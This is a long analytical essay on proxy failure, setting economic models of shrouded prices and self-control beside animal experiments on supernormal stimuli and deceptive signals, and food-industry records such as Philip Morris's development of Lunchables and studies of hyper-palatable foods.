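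The theory predicts that people will cut back now if they expect higher prices later. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, Gruber and Köszegi argue that earlier evidence for this was fragile. They tested the prediction using US state cigarette taxes, and found that consumption fell after states enacted tax increases but before the increases took effect. This is good evidence that smokers look ahead, but weaker evidence that their plans are consistent, because a smoker who looks ahead may still fail to carry out a plan.

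Gary Becker and George Stigler defended advertising in a similar way in 1977. According to John and colleagues, Becker and Stigler thought advertising serves customers' goals because it mainly informs people and isn't meant to change their tastes. Passers-by who smell a Cinnabon shop, for example, learn that there are fresh rolls inside. The opposing view is that marketing can change what people want.

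An essay from the Foundation for Economic Education uses Akerlof and Shiller's idea of equilibrium against them. If people really would prefer not to buy Cinnabon's rolls, another entrepreneur could profit by offering them what they do want, so a market full of unwilling customers is not in equilibrium.

Repeat purchases also protect customers. A critical review in the Claremont Review of Books points out that people can easily replace some products that prove unacceptable. Suppose a satisfied customer buys a snack every week for 50 weeks. The maker earns 20 cents on each honest snack, or $10 in total, and 30 cents on each hollow one. If the customer notices the difference and leaves after 10 weeks, the maker earns only $3 from the hollow snack. The hollow snack earns more than the honest one only if the customer takes at least 34 weeks to notice.

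Repeat purchase protects people well against stale biscuits, which they notice immediately, but poorly against a lack of fibre, which few people could trace to a particular snack. It is also only a proxy for satisfaction, because people may come back either because they enjoyed a snack or because they can't resist the smell, and the sales figures look the same in both cases.

### When no firm gains by informing customers

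*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows why FEE's entrepreneur may never appear. In the paper's example, a hotel room costs $100 to supply. Guests who don't think ahead also spend $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost the hotel nothing. Competition therefore brings the advertised room price down to $80.

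A rival could charge $100, make all the extras free and warn guests about the other hotel's prices. But once guests understand the trick, they can take the $80 room and avoid the extras. Even with $10 worth of inconvenience, they are $10 better off than at the rival. The warning helps guests but doesn't bring the rival any business, a problem that Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing".

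The outcome depends on the share of guests who ignore the extras, $\alpha$, the highest price that hotels can charge for them, $\bar{p}$, and the cost of avoiding them, $e$ (no longer effort). A hotel that hides the price collects an average of $\alpha\bar{p}$ per guest. A hotel that reveals it can charge everyone $e$, since informed guests would avoid anything more expensive. Hotels therefore hide the price if

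$$\alpha > \frac{e}{\bar{p}},$$

which is one half in this example. If 60% of guests ignore the extras, the room costs $88. Careful guests then bear a total cost of $98 and the others pay $108. If only 40% ignore them, hotels reveal the price and everyone pays $100. Hotels earn the same profit in both cases, because competition turns the careless guests' overpayments into cheaper rooms. Low profits are therefore no evidence that firms aren't exploiting anyone.

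If all customers reasoned well, they would assume that a hidden price was high, and every firm would reveal its prices. But Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners claimed to know the cost of printing when they bought the printer.

Hidden prices are harder to sustain when customers learn. Suppose customers face the same extra charge ten times, and the careless ones pay it eight times before learning to avoid it. The share of careless customers that guarantees a hidden-price equilibrium then rises from 50% to 62.5%. If careless customers learn after five payments, no share is large enough to guarantee it. Gabaix and Laibson also mention evidence that customers pay less in extra bank fees the longer they stay with a bank. But new customers keep arriving, existing ones forget, and firms invent new ways to hide charges.

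Food fits the hotel example imperfectly, because nobody can eat a snack and opt out of what it lacks. The paper's mutual fund example seems closer. A fund company that explained why picking stocks doesn't work would send its customers to index funds, which earn fund companies relatively little. A snack maker that taught people to distrust flavouring might similarly send them to apples and oats. FEE's argument works best when customers can check that the alternative is better and will buy it from the firm that told them about it.

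### Failures inside firms and failures in customers' senses

John and colleagues accept that markets correct some proxy failures. Suppose a sales department rewards its staff for the number of phone calls they make. The staff may keep calls short and make fewer sales. If profits fall far enough, managers have to change the measure or the firm may go bankrupt. John and colleagues contrast this with an apocryphal story about a Soviet nail factory. The factory made millions of flimsy nails when officials rewarded the number of nails, and a single enormous nail when they rewarded weight.

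This pressure corrects only the failures that reduce profits. If a smell makes people buy a food that doesn't nourish them, the failure is in the customers' senses and the firm gains from it. John and colleagues call this "proxy appropriation", the use of a failure at one level to serve a goal at another, and suggest fast food as an example. Good management could therefore make things worse for customers, because a firm that measures their responses accurately should find a bypass route sooner than a badly run one.

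In the University of Bonn interview *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), Braganza argued that markets limit proxy failure inside firms because bankruptcy removes firms that pursue the wrong measure. But consumption and profit are only proxies for welfare, and Braganza doubts that anything similar corrects a whole economy that pursues the wrong measure.

### Aspartame and the choice of a goal

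Sugar tastes sweet because its molecules bind to a receptor on the tongue. Aspartame binds to the same receptor, and John and colleagues put its effect at 200 times that of ordinary sugar by weight. A drink maker can therefore match the sweetness of a sugary drink with a tiny amount of aspartame. This removes the energy that sweetness usually signals, but it doesn't make the cue any stronger than usual.

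A drink sweetened with aspartame triggers the sweetness receptor while supplying little of the energy that the receptor evolved to find. This defeats the receptor's evolved purpose but serves a buyer who wants something sweet with fewer calories. John and colleagues therefore treat aspartame as proxy appropriation by the buyer, and fast food as appropriation by the firm.

Whether a diet drink works depends on what the person drinking it needs. Someone with diabetes whose blood sugar has dropped too low needs sugar, and a diet drink picked up by mistake would taste right but wouldn't help. A diet drink can also fail someone who chose it deliberately. If they bought it to lose weight, its lower calorie count is only a proxy for that goal, and feeding trials are needed to find out whether sweeteners help.

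As with the candy bar, the verdict depends on whose goal we choose. Sacco takes the organism's implicit goal to be survival and health, and argues that economists have mistaken pleasure for that goal. By this standard, many birthday cakes would be failures even if the guests enjoyed them. John and colleagues require only that we don't assume people's choices match what they want on reflection.

The market may shape even people's considered wishes, though. Braganza (2022), in *Market paternalism*, argues that markets can change people's preferences and beliefs in ways that increase consumption, without anyone planning it. A reasonable standard for food is still the buyer's own aim, stated before the purchase and with knowledge of the contents. This standard is imperfect because sellers may have influenced that aim and it ignores harm to others.

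### Distinguishing exploitation from satisfied preference

We can apply this standard by looking for conflicts between what people plan and what they do. Suppose that eating a packet of biscuits gives someone 6 units of pleasure now and takes away 10 units of health later, and that the person gives future effects half the weight of immediate ones. Once the packet is open, eating the biscuits seems to bring a gain of $6 - 5 = 1$. The day before, both effects are still in the future and get half weight, so eating the biscuits seems to bring a loss of $(10 - 6)/2 = 2$. The person therefore plans not to eat the biscuits but eats them anyway, and would have given up as much as 2 units the day before to keep them out of the house.

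Someone with a consistent plan would have no reason to pay to remove the option of eating the biscuits. Demand for commitment devices, such as a lockable biscuit tin or a small packet that costs more per biscuit, is therefore good evidence of a conflict, especially if people say they are buying them to limit themselves. Low demand is weaker evidence that people are satisfied, because those who overestimate their self-control see no need for such devices. If FEE's argument is right, firms should sell these devices wherever customers want them, so a large trade in them would show both that the conflict was common and that firms were helping customers manage it.

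Regret is easier to measure but also easier to fake, since people may say they regret a snack to sound sensible. Their regret is more convincing if they say beforehand that they don't want to buy the snack again and then keep buying it. A single failed attempt to cut down is weak evidence, because the person may have found it harder than expected and reasonably decided it wasn't worth it. Ten failed attempts are harder to explain this way, since by then the person should know how hard it is.

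All of these signs could also appear if human senses were a poor match for modern food and no firm had tried to exploit them. To attribute the signs to firms' search for a stronger response, we would need to find that they became more common as firms refined a product. For example, people might regret eating the latest version of a snack more often than an earlier version that cost the same and was equally easy to buy.

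## Exaggerated and faked signals among animals

Economic models of exaggerated cues assume that a stronger cue keeps winning customers even when it exceeds anything in nature. Biologists can test this assumption on birds by making an artificial bill or egg unlike any they have encountered and counting how often they respond to it. Animals also deceive one another, so we can compare animals that encounter a misleading cue by accident with animals that face a deceiver.

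### Model bills and model eggs

A herring gull chick pecks at the red patch on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent brings up food. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen showed chicks model heads with patches of different colours. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) point out in *Tinbergen revisited* that the chicks originally pecked more at a black patch than a red one, although people often cite the experiment as evidence that chicks prefer red. Tinbergen later blamed this result on the design, which had presented the red patch more often than the others, and adjusted the data without running a corrected experiment.

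Ten Cate and colleagues ran both versions of the experiment. Red was the chicks' favourite when they saw all the models equally often, but not when they saw red more often, because the extra showings made them lose interest in the red patch disproportionately. So even very young chicks may start to ignore a cue that never brings food.

In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck reported that the most effective model was a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, which looked nothing like a gull. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested the rod on a related species. The chicks' preference for the rod seems real, but its size varied a lot between series. In one series, chicks pecked at the rod 21.7 times in 30 seconds and at a normal model head 17.1 times. In another, the rod got twice as many pecks as the head (20.9 against 10.4), and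 in a third the difference was small enough to be chance (22.0 against 20.1).

The white rings contributed most. Adding them to a normal head raised pecking from 10.4 to 17.1, while a longer or thinner bill made almost no difference. Pecking also varied with the rod's width, rising from 13.3 at 1 mm to about 18.6 at 3 to 4.5 mm, then falling to 15.7 at 12 mm. Exaggerating a supernormal stimulus further can therefore make it less appealing.

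It is unclear what the rod exaggerates. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that a chick in the nest sees the bill from below, where the red patch looks long and narrow, but chicks pecked no more than usual when Ross-Smith showed them a model bill from that angle. Chicks did prefer food that was red, thin or striped, so the rod may resemble food more than it resembles a bill. The preference could also be an accidental by-product of the chick's nervous system.

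Experiments with eggs give a simpler example of exaggeration. Tinbergen found that an oystercatcher would choose a giant artificial egg over its own. His student Gerard Baerends made about 200 fake eggs, including giant and square ones, and swapped them for real eggs in a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen, the gulls responded to shape and size but cared little about spots or colour. The evidence on colour is mixed, however, because Ross-Smith lists herring gulls among the birds with supernormal preferences for both egg size and colour.

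Animals usually respond to several cues at once, and a strong one can make up for a weak one. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, describes male grayling butterflies that chase dark, fluttering females. Males rarely chased a white model that glided, but painting it dark or making it flutter improved their response equally well. Male sticklebacks courted a crude dummy with a swollen belly more intensely than a real dead female with a normal one. If human responses to food also add up, a food maker could compensate for a missing cue by exaggerating another.

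A wasp that hunts honeybees is harder to fool because it checks cues in order. It hovers near anything that looks roughly like a bee, including a stick on a moving thread, but seizes it only if it smells of bee. Tinbergen found that the wasp would seize a scented stick but not sting it, probably because the stick felt wrong. A deceiver would have to fake every cue, and exaggerating the first one wouldn't help.

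### Why the response can keep rising

*A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* (Staddon, 1975) gives the usual evolutionary explanation. Selection can only act against mistakes that animals make. If a gull's eggs are 6 to 8 cm long and the other objects near its nest are small pebbles, a gull that prefers 7 cm objects and a gull that prefers the largest object will both ignore the pebbles and retrieve their eggs. Selection will not remove the second preference until somebody puts a 15 cm egg beside the nest.

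Learning can produce a similar bias, called *peak shift*. An animal learns that one stimulus brings a reward and that a similar one doesn't, and then responds most strongly to a new stimulus on the far side of the rewarded one. In the standard explanation, the attraction to the rewarded stimulus and the aversion to the unrewarded one both spread to similar stimuli. Suppose a bird learns that berries with a redness of 5 are sweet and berries with a redness of 4 are not. With invented strengths for the two effects, the result might be:

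| Redness | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction learned from sweet berries | 8 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Aversion learned from unripe berries | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Net response | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The bird responds most to a redness of 6, which it has never seen, because its aversion fades faster than its attraction between 5 and 6. If berries with a redness of 6 had also been bad, the two aversions would have cancelled out and left the peak at 5. *When time matters* predicts this result for experiments with an unrewarded stimulus on each side of the rewarded one. As in Staddon's argument, the bias depends on the animal meeting bad options on only one side.

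Peak shift is usually modest. Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, describe it as a directional but limited preference. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* reports a weak shift in bumblebees, which responded about as strongly to a new stimulus as to the rewarded one.

How far the response rises seems to depend on the type of cue. In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed experiments on animals from insects to humans. When a new stimulus rearranged the same total amount of stimulation, responses peaked close to the familiar stimulus and were not much higher than the response to it. When the new stimulus provided more stimulation, as a louder sound does, responses often kept rising. They found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal responses,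 whether the animal had learned the response or inherited it.

For food, this suggests that makers would gain more by strengthening a smell or a sweet taste than by changing a food's shape.

An animal can have such a preference before another animal exploits it. Males of one species of túngara frog add a suffix to their mating call. Males of the related *Physalaemus coloradorum* don't, but Ross-Smith cites evidence that their females prefer calls with the suffix. The preference therefore seems to be older than the signal, which supports the part of the chance-mismatch account that the thesis also needs.

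### Misleading cues with and without a deceiver

In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia that tried to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny like a female beetle, but much bigger. They exaggerated the cue (extremal failure) and supplied no mate (causal failure). The brewery didn't design them to attract beetles, so a compound failure can arise by chance.

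People leave thousands of kinds of object in the countryside, and researchers write papers only about the ones that attract beetles. A brewery doesn't sell more beer when one of its bottles attracts a beetle, so it has no reason to make the next bottle more attractive to them. A deceiver that gains from the response it triggers can become better at triggering it over many generations.

**Cuckoo chicks.** A common cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the host feeds the chick. Rebecca Kilner and colleagues found in 1999 that a single cuckoo chick calls fast enough to sound like a whole brood of reed warblers, which makes up for having only one open mouth to show. Although the call is extraordinary for one chick, the hosts work only about as hard as they would to feed a normal brood.

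Cuckoo nestlings' begging calls don't make every bird bring more food. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports an experiment in which barn swallows, which rarely raise cuckoos, heard recordings of the calls. The parents did not bring more food. Males brought less, and so did females when the calls came from cuckoos raised by common hosts. This is evidence against treating the calls as a supernormal stimulus for birds in general. One explanation is that they exploit the responses of particular hosts.

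**Sexually deceptive orchids.** Some orchids imitate the scent of a female bee or wasp. A male tries to mate with the flower and carries away its pollen, but gets neither a mate nor nectar. This is causal failure. It becomes a compound failure if the flower also releases more scent than a real female, as at least one Australian species apparently does.

**Substitute pigments.** Many female fish and birds prefer males with red or orange colouring. This colour often comes from carotenoids, pigments that animals must get from food, so it can show that a male feeds well. But John and colleagues point out that some male fish make other red pigments themselves, which may be easier than getting carotenoids from food, and that some male birds have feather structures that make the same amount of pigment look more colourful. Females can't always distinguish these colours from those that come from carotenoids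 alone.

Guppies are the standard example for fish, but they don't fit well with the idea that males substitute a pigment they can easily make for carotenoids from their diet. If males made the substitute to hide a bad diet, they should make more of it in streams with few carotenoids. In 2001, Gregory Grether and colleagues found that males instead made more of it where carotenoids were plentiful, which kept the mixture of pigments, and so the shade of orange, fairly constant. Males can make the substitute, but they don't seem to use it to replace scarce carotenoids.

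Male nursery-web spiders offer females prey wrapped in silk, but some wrap a plant fragment or an empty husk instead. In experiments that Maria Albo and colleagues published in 2011, females accepted worthless gifts about as often as real ones but ended the mating sooner when the gift was worthless. The silk hides the contents but doesn't make the gift more impressive than usual, so this is causal failure without exaggeration.

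**Newborn marsupials.** Some marsupials bear more young than they have teats, and the newborns race to reach one. One observer saw 18 newborn opossums compete for 13 teats. John and colleagues suggest that the race selects for exceptionally strong forearms, and that an otherwise weak newborn with strong forearms can beat a healthier one that has developed evenly. This resembles the budget theorem, in which a search takes resources from whatever the score doesn't measure. But John and colleagues are interpreting the race, and they give no measurements of what the rest of the body loses.

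**Embryo hormones.** The bodies of female primates once used luteinizing hormone in early pregnancy as a sign that an embryo was viable. John and colleagues describe how embryos came to produce a similar hormone, chorionic gonadotropin, with the same effect. Mutations then made it last longer in the blood. Embryos now produce what one researcher called "heroic" amounts, and mothers' bodies require that much. The signal has escalated, but it may still be informative, since an embryo that can't produce enough of the hormone may well be unhealthy.

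| Case | Did the producer gain from the response? | Is the cue exaggerated? | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer bottle | No | Yes | Both |
| Cuckoo calls | Yes | For a single chick, but probably not for a brood | Causal, arguably both |
| Deceptive orchids | Yes | In some species | Causal, sometimes both |
| Substitute pigments | Yes | No clear sign in guppies | Causal at most |
| Worthless spider gifts | Yes | No | Causal |
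| Marsupial forearms | Yes | Probably | Both, if the rest of the body loses out |
| Embryo hormones | Yes | Yes | Both, if the hormone has become less informative |

### Do the two failures occur together more often when there is a deceiver?

These cases don't show that optimizers competing for a cue both exaggerate it and strip out what it signals. Both happen in the only case without a deceiver, but two of the six other cases show no exaggeration. The other four show both only in some species or on a particular interpretation.

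Causal failure appears throughout the table partly because of how people choose examples. Biologists call a signal deceptive when it no longer carries the information it evolved to convey, so any list of deceptive signals will be full of such cases. It is more informative to compare how often deceptive and honest signallers exaggerate. Female widowbirds, for instance, prefer males whose tails an experimenter has lengthened, but this doesn't make a naturally long tail deceptive.

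A fairer test would compare pairs of related species in which only one has an easy way to produce the cue without the quality it signals. Researchers would measure the strength of the cue and the quality in both species, without choosing pairs for their striking results. The thesis predicts that the species with the easy route would more often have both a stronger cue and less of the quality.

The mixed results fit Demski and Garrabrant's suggestion that causal failure tends to appear before extremal failure as optimization gets stronger. They also fit a simpler explanation, which is that a mimic often succeeds by looking ordinary and exaggeration can give it away. In that case the response stops rising once the cue passes its natural range, and the thesis doesn't predict exaggeration.

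Animal studies give good evidence for two of the thesis's conditions. The experiments with models measure how responses change when a cue goes beyond its natural range, and the cases of deception show that bypass routes exist and that evolution can produce them without any intent to cheat. But these studies don't show how often food companies use such routes, because companies have to consider prices, laws and their reputations, and their customers can read labels.

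The biologist Eva Ringler and her co-authors point out in a preprint that a response may look misdirected because researchers have overlooked the animal's development, its social setting or a delayed reward. For example, a naive gull chick that pecks at many kinds of object may learn sooner what food looks like. Ross-Smith found that chicks start with flexible responses and adjust them quickly with experience.

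### How signals stay honest

The red spot on an adult gull's bill suggests that a signal can remain honest even when receivers are easy to fool. Carotenoids probably colour the spot, so a gull would need a good diet to produce a bright one. Ross-Smith notes that when researchers gave breeding female lesser black-backed gulls extra carotenoids, both their colouring and the quality of their eggs improved.

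In *Families on the spot* (2009), researchers enlarged the red spot of one parent in pairs of yellow-legged gulls, and its partner doubled its feeding effort. The partners evidently couldn't tell that the larger spot was fake. Gulls are usually protected from such fakes because they can't paint their own spots, but the experiment removed that protection by enlarging the spot without changing the quality it signals. Chicks also respond to the spot, and *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* found that even natural differences in its size strongly affected how hard they begged.

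A signal can also stay honest because producing it harms the signaler, an idea biologists call the handicap principle. Suppose each unit of display brings any male a benefit of 10 but does 6 units of harm to a healthy male and 14 to a sick one. The healthy male gains 4 per unit and the sick one loses 4, so only healthy males display. If the harm were 6 for both, both would display and females would learn nothing about their health. The harm must therefore differ with the male's quality, and a large harm alone isn't enough.

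Flavouring fails this test because a gram of it costs the maker of a snack with little nutrition no more than it costs the maker of a nourishing one. A strong smell could be an honest signal in this way only if it were cheaper to produce in nourishing food.

Biologists disagree about how often the handicap principle applies. John and colleagues report that some treat it as an established scientific principle and others as an error. A rival explanation, dating back to Charles Darwin and the statistician Ronald Fisher, is that a preference and a display can spread together even if the display does not indicate quality.

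### Why receivers correct slowly

Selection also favours receivers that resist deception. Female spiders deceived by a male recover part of their loss by cutting the mating short, and many birds throw cuckoo eggs out of their nests.

Such resistance is worthwhile only if deception is common enough. Suppose that 5 nests in 100 contain a cuckoo, and that a host saves 2 future chicks by abandoning such a nest. Suspicious hosts detect every cuckoo but also mistakenly abandon 3% of normal broods, losing 4 chicks each time. Per 100 nests, suspicion saves 10 chicks and loses about 11, so trusting hosts do better. If 10 nests in 100 contained a cuckoo, suspicion would save 20 chicks and lose about 11. Deception can therefore persist while it is rare, even though it badly harms every victim.

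Defences also lag when animals can't detect a fake or have only recently encountered it. A female fish can't select against a substitute pigment if she can't distinguish it from the original, and jewel beetles have had only a few decades to evolve a defence against beer bottles.

A receiver's best choice may also depend on what other receivers prefer. Fisher argued that a peahen who preferred short tails would have short-tailed sons, whom other peahens would reject. She would therefore have fewer grandchildren, even if tail length had nothing to do with health. John and colleagues compare this to Princeton University's attempt to stop grade inflation. No other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually dropped the policy.

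When receivers do respond, deceivers can adapt again, a cycle John and colleagues call the "proxy treadmill". If receivers demand more of the same cue, it escalates, as embryo hormones have. If they start to use an additional cue, the signal becomes more elaborate, and the new cue helps only until deceivers find an easy way to produce it too. A cue can therefore keep rising for generations while receivers learn no more from it than they did at the start.

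## What company records and food composition data show

A food company can compare sixty versions of a drink in a single project, whereas a cuckoo's call changes over many generations. The company's records can show which ingredients the developers varied and what they were trying to increase. Food composition data show whether the resulting products still contain the nutrient that their strong taste normally signals.

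### How developers find the best-liked recipe

In an interview with Retro Report, the American food scientist and market researcher Howard Moskowitz described his early research, in which he gave people about eight sugar solutions of different strengths and asked how sweet each one tasted and how much they liked it. Liking rises with the amount of sugar, peaks at what Moskowitz calls the "bliss point", and then falls. Dinerstein's *When Preservation Becomes Persuasion* places this research at the US Army's Natick laboratory, which wanted soldiers to eat enough of their unappetizing rations.

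A commercial search applies the same idea to several ingredients at once:

1. Developers choose which ingredients to vary and make a range of recipes.
2. Panels of consumers taste the recipes and score them.
3. Analysts fit an equation, called a response surface, that predicts the score of any recipe in the range, including those nobody has made.
4. They find the recipe with the highest predicted score, make it and check it with new tasters.
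5. They look for cheaper recipes that score almost as well.

The journalist Moss reports in *10 Food Secrets You Need to Know* that Moskowitz tested 61 formulas for a new Dr Pepper flavour in 3,904 tastings, then used regression to find the best one. Moss's longer account, part of which Grandmother Africa reposted, lists three ingredients to vary: a cherry flavouring, a vanilla flavouring and a sweet Dr Pepper-flavoured syrup. Thirty of the formulas were for a diet version, so about half the project looked for the best-liked drink without the energy that sweetness signals. The score would not have favoured a more nourishing recipe. But Moskowitz didn't strip anything out either, since this was a new flavour and no earlier version had contained real cherries.

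The fifth step is easy because a response surface is nearly flat around its peak. *Development and Optimization of Peanut-Based Beverages* gives an equation for how much people liked mixtures of two components, $A$ and $B$, whose shares add up to 1:

$$\text{liking} = 5.81A + 5.60B + 7.76AB.$$

Software chose a mixture with 60% $A$, which the equation predicts will score 7.59. Reducing $A$ to 40% lowers the predicted score by only 0.04, so if $A$ were the expensive component, a manufacturer could use a third less of it with almost no effect on liking. Reducing it to 20% would lower the score by 0.7, which tasters would be more likely to notice.

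Developers can also look for a range of recipes that score well instead of the single best one. In *Sensory optimization of crackers developed from high‐quality cassava flour*, researchers overlaid the plots for taste, crispiness, puffiness and overall liking, picked a recipe from the area where all four scored well, and tested it with 75 consumers. A company with many acceptable recipes can choose among them by cost.

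This kind of search resembles the version of the nutrient example in which appeal peaked at a cue of 6. The maker had no reason to make the cue stronger than that, but still removed the nutrient to save money. A real search exaggerates the cue only if appeal peaks above the strength found in ordinary food.

### What Philip Morris optimized in Lunchables

Lunchables are trays of crackers, processed meat and processed cheese that American children stack into small sandwiches. The tobacco company Philip Morris bought General Foods in 1985, while the product was still in development, and later merged it with Kraft. *Tobacco Industry Contributions to the Development of Ultraprocessed Food* (Schmidt, 2026) traces the history of Lunchables through internal documents that lawsuits made public. Schmidt found that Philip Morris applied two of its methods for developing cigarettes, building products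 around consumers' pleasure and reformulating them when customers began to worry about their health.

KQED's *Here’s How Philip Morris Designed Lunchables to Hook Generations of Kids* reports that the company tested 17 prototypes on children and concluded that the children wanted to feel in control. For mothers, designers added a clear window, because women felt better about food they could see, and a yellow band that made the box look like a present. *How Big Tobacco Helped Shape the Design of Ultra-Processed Foods* (Colliver, 2026) quotes an executive as saying that "Lunchables aren't about lunch". The Examination's *A researcher explains how Big Tobacco engineered Lunchables to target kids* (2026) reports that first-year sales reached $200 million.

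Most of these features have little to do with the food's taste. The toy-like tray and gift-like box raised customers' response without changing how nourishing the lunch was. That makes them bypass routes, but they don't exaggerate any cue that once signalled nutrients.

The low-fat version comes closer to the thesis. Nautilus' *How Big Tobacco Marketing Made It into Our Lunch Boxes* (2026) reports that developers took fat out of the meat with a chemical process first used to decaffeinate coffee and remove nicotine from tobacco. The meat then tasted worse, so they added substances that imitate fat. To improve the taste, they brought in Philip Morris's experts on nicotine and flavour and recorded consumers' brain waves during taste tests. The Chicago Tribune had earlier used tobacco-lawsuit documents to describe a 1991 meeting where a Philip Morris researcher and Kraft neuroscientists discussed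 how to study nerve impulses in rats or people.

With low-fat Lunchables, the company deliberately separated a cue from what it signals because parents were worried about fat, much as a drink maker uses aspartame for people who want less sugar. The developers were trying to restore the taste of the ordinary product, not exceed it. The case is therefore good evidence that firms look for ways to supply a cue without what it signals, and can find them, but it doesn't show a firm exaggerating a cue while removing something the customer wanted. To find an example of that, researchers would need the recipes, ingredient costs and taste scores of successive versions of a product.

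The executives' own words are consistent with wanting either to exploit customers or to please them, and a firm with either aim would run focus groups and taste tests. In 1990 Geoffrey Bible, a tobacco executive who moved to Kraft General Foods, spoke of exploring the "sometimes-murky recesses of the customer's attitudes". In 1995 he told shareholders that the company kept finding ways to satisfy consumers, and gave its $700 million fat-free food business as an example.

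The documents are also a selective record, because they reached public archives through litigation against tobacco companies. Few food companies have had to release anything comparable, so it is hard to know how typical Philip Morris was. Colliver notes that Schmidt is an expert witness for plaintiffs in litigation over infant formula.

### Cigarettes and ultra-processed foods

The nutrition researcher Carlos Monteiro created the NOVA classification, which sorts foods by how much industrial processing they go through. *Ultra-processed foods* are industrial formulations of refined ingredients and additives that home cooks don't normally use, such as soft drinks, packaged snacks and most breakfast cereals.

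Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt (2026) argue in *From Tobacco to Ultraprocessed Food* that manufacturers design ultra-processed foods in much the same way as cigarettes. They describe their article as a conceptual analysis, not a systematic review. They took a framework from the history of cigarettes and looked for literature on the corresponding features of food. This method is good at finding parallels but gives no estimate of how common they are. Gearhardt has consulted for law firms and public health charities on ultra-processed food, according to a disclosure in *Beyond False Dichotomies in Ultra‐Processed Food Policy*.

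Most cigarettes contain 1% to 2% nicotine by weight. Manufacturers could supply much more, but smokers might then feel sick or dizzy, and with less they don't get the effect they want. Tomatoes and aubergines, which belong to the same plant family as tobacco, contain at most 100 nanograms of nicotine per gram, so even a 1% cigarette has about 100,000 times the concentration.

Similarly, a drink can be too sweet, so the best-liked drink is much less sweet than syrup. But it still contains about 10% to 12% sugar, compared with 7% in breast milk and 4.8% in cow's milk. Extremal failure therefore requires only a cue outside the natural range, not the strongest possible one.

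The comparison is less convincing for solid food. Gearhardt and colleagues contrast saltine crackers and pretzels, at about 70% carbohydrate, with potatoes, at 17% to 20%. Much of that difference is water, and uncooked rice has an even higher percentage of carbohydrate than crackers. They also contrast sweets that are 55% to 81% sugar with fruit, but honey is about 80% sugar. They note that wild primates prize honey but can find it hard to get, so a sweet shop may differ from a forest less in how sweet its sweetest food is than in how easy sweet food is to get.

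The evidence is stronger for combinations of carbohydrate and fat. The foods that people most often describe as addictive, such as chocolate, ice cream, crisps and pizza, tend to contain 25% to 50% carbohydrate and 10% to 35% fat. Adults rarely find whole foods rich in both, but infants get both from breast milk, in which sugar supplies roughly 40% of the calories and fat about half.

Cigarette makers grind tobacco scraps into a pulp, reshape them into uniform sheets and treat nicotine with ammonia so that it reaches the brain faster. Food makers strip out fibre, protein and water, which slow digestion, and may use enzymes to break down starch. Removing fibre strengthens the effect by speeding up the reward, so a manufacturer has reason to do it even if it saves no money. This links exaggerating a cue to stripping out what it signals more directly than a budget does.

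Makers can also adjust how long a flavour lasts. On the television programme *60 Minutes*, two employees of the flavour company Givaudan said they wanted an initial burst and a finish that didn't linger, so that people would eat more. When the interviewer asked whether they were trying to create an addictive taste, one replied, "That's a good word." Two people's comments can't establish what the whole industry does, but they describe a goal beyond making food pleasant, since a flavour that lingered might be just as enjoyable and sell less.

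Strawberry-flavoured foods often contain no fruit. Synthetic flavourings supply the smell, emulsifiers the creamy texture and dyes the colour. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, makers fake each cue separately, and the fakes together can still cost less than strawberries. Customers can't tell which compounds they are smelling from a label that says only "natural flavors" or "artificial flavors".

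Preservatives and packaging let shops sell both cigarettes and snacks almost anywhere, and microwave ovens made frozen meals easier to eat, much as lighters made cigarettes easier to smoke. People may eat more of a food simply because it is always within reach, so rising sales are poor evidence that a stronger cue caused the increase.

**Health claims.** When smokers became worried about their health, companies sold them filtered and "light" cigarettes, and many smokers compensated by inhaling more deeply or smoking more. Gearhardt and colleagues see the same pattern in foods labeled "low fat" and "sugar free". A label is another proxy, and once customers choose by it, firms have a reason to improve the wording as well as the food, or only the wording.

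### Hyper-palatable foods and tobacco-owned brands

Researchers at the University of Kansas have tried to measure such combinations. They call a food *hyper-palatable* if it passes both thresholds for at least one of three pairs of nutrients. Jun, Knowles and Fazzino (2025), in *Examination of hyper-palatable foods and their nutrient characteristics using globally crowdsourced data*, applied the thresholds to 314,229 foods from 17 countries. They give their averages as percentages above each threshold, and the last column of the table converts these into amounts.

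| Type | Thresholds | Average food of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Fat and sodium | More than 25% of calories from fat, and at least 0.30% sodium by weight | 54% and 0.69% |
| Fat and sugar | More than 20% of calories from fat, and more than 20% from sugar | 41% and 34% |
| Carbohydrate and sodium | More than 40% of calories from carbohydrate, and at least 0.20% sodium by weight | 56% and 0.66% |

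An earlier study, *US tobacco companies selectively disseminated hyper-palatable foods into the US food system* (Fazzino, Jun and colleagues, 2023), used the same definition to compare brands. The researchers identified which brands tobacco companies owned and looked up their foods in US government nutrition data for 1988 to 2001. The 105 foods from these brands were 29% more likely than 587 other foods to be hyper-palatable because of their fat and sodium, and 80% more likely because of their carbohydrate and sodium.

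By 2018 the difference had disappeared. More than 57% of foods passed the thresholds for fat and sodium, and more than 17% passed those for carbohydrate and sodium, whether or not a tobacco company had once owned the brand. In a passage Fenster quotes in *US Tobacco Companies & Hyper-Palatable Foods*, Fazzino and colleagues suggest that other companies saw how well the tobacco-owned brands competed and began to make similar foods.

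This is what we would expect from the bakery example, where a recipe spreads because it sells. But the brands would also have converged if all the companies had faced the same customers and the same falling ingredient prices. Evidence that rivals changed their recipes soon after losing sales to a tobacco-owned brand would support copying as the explanation.

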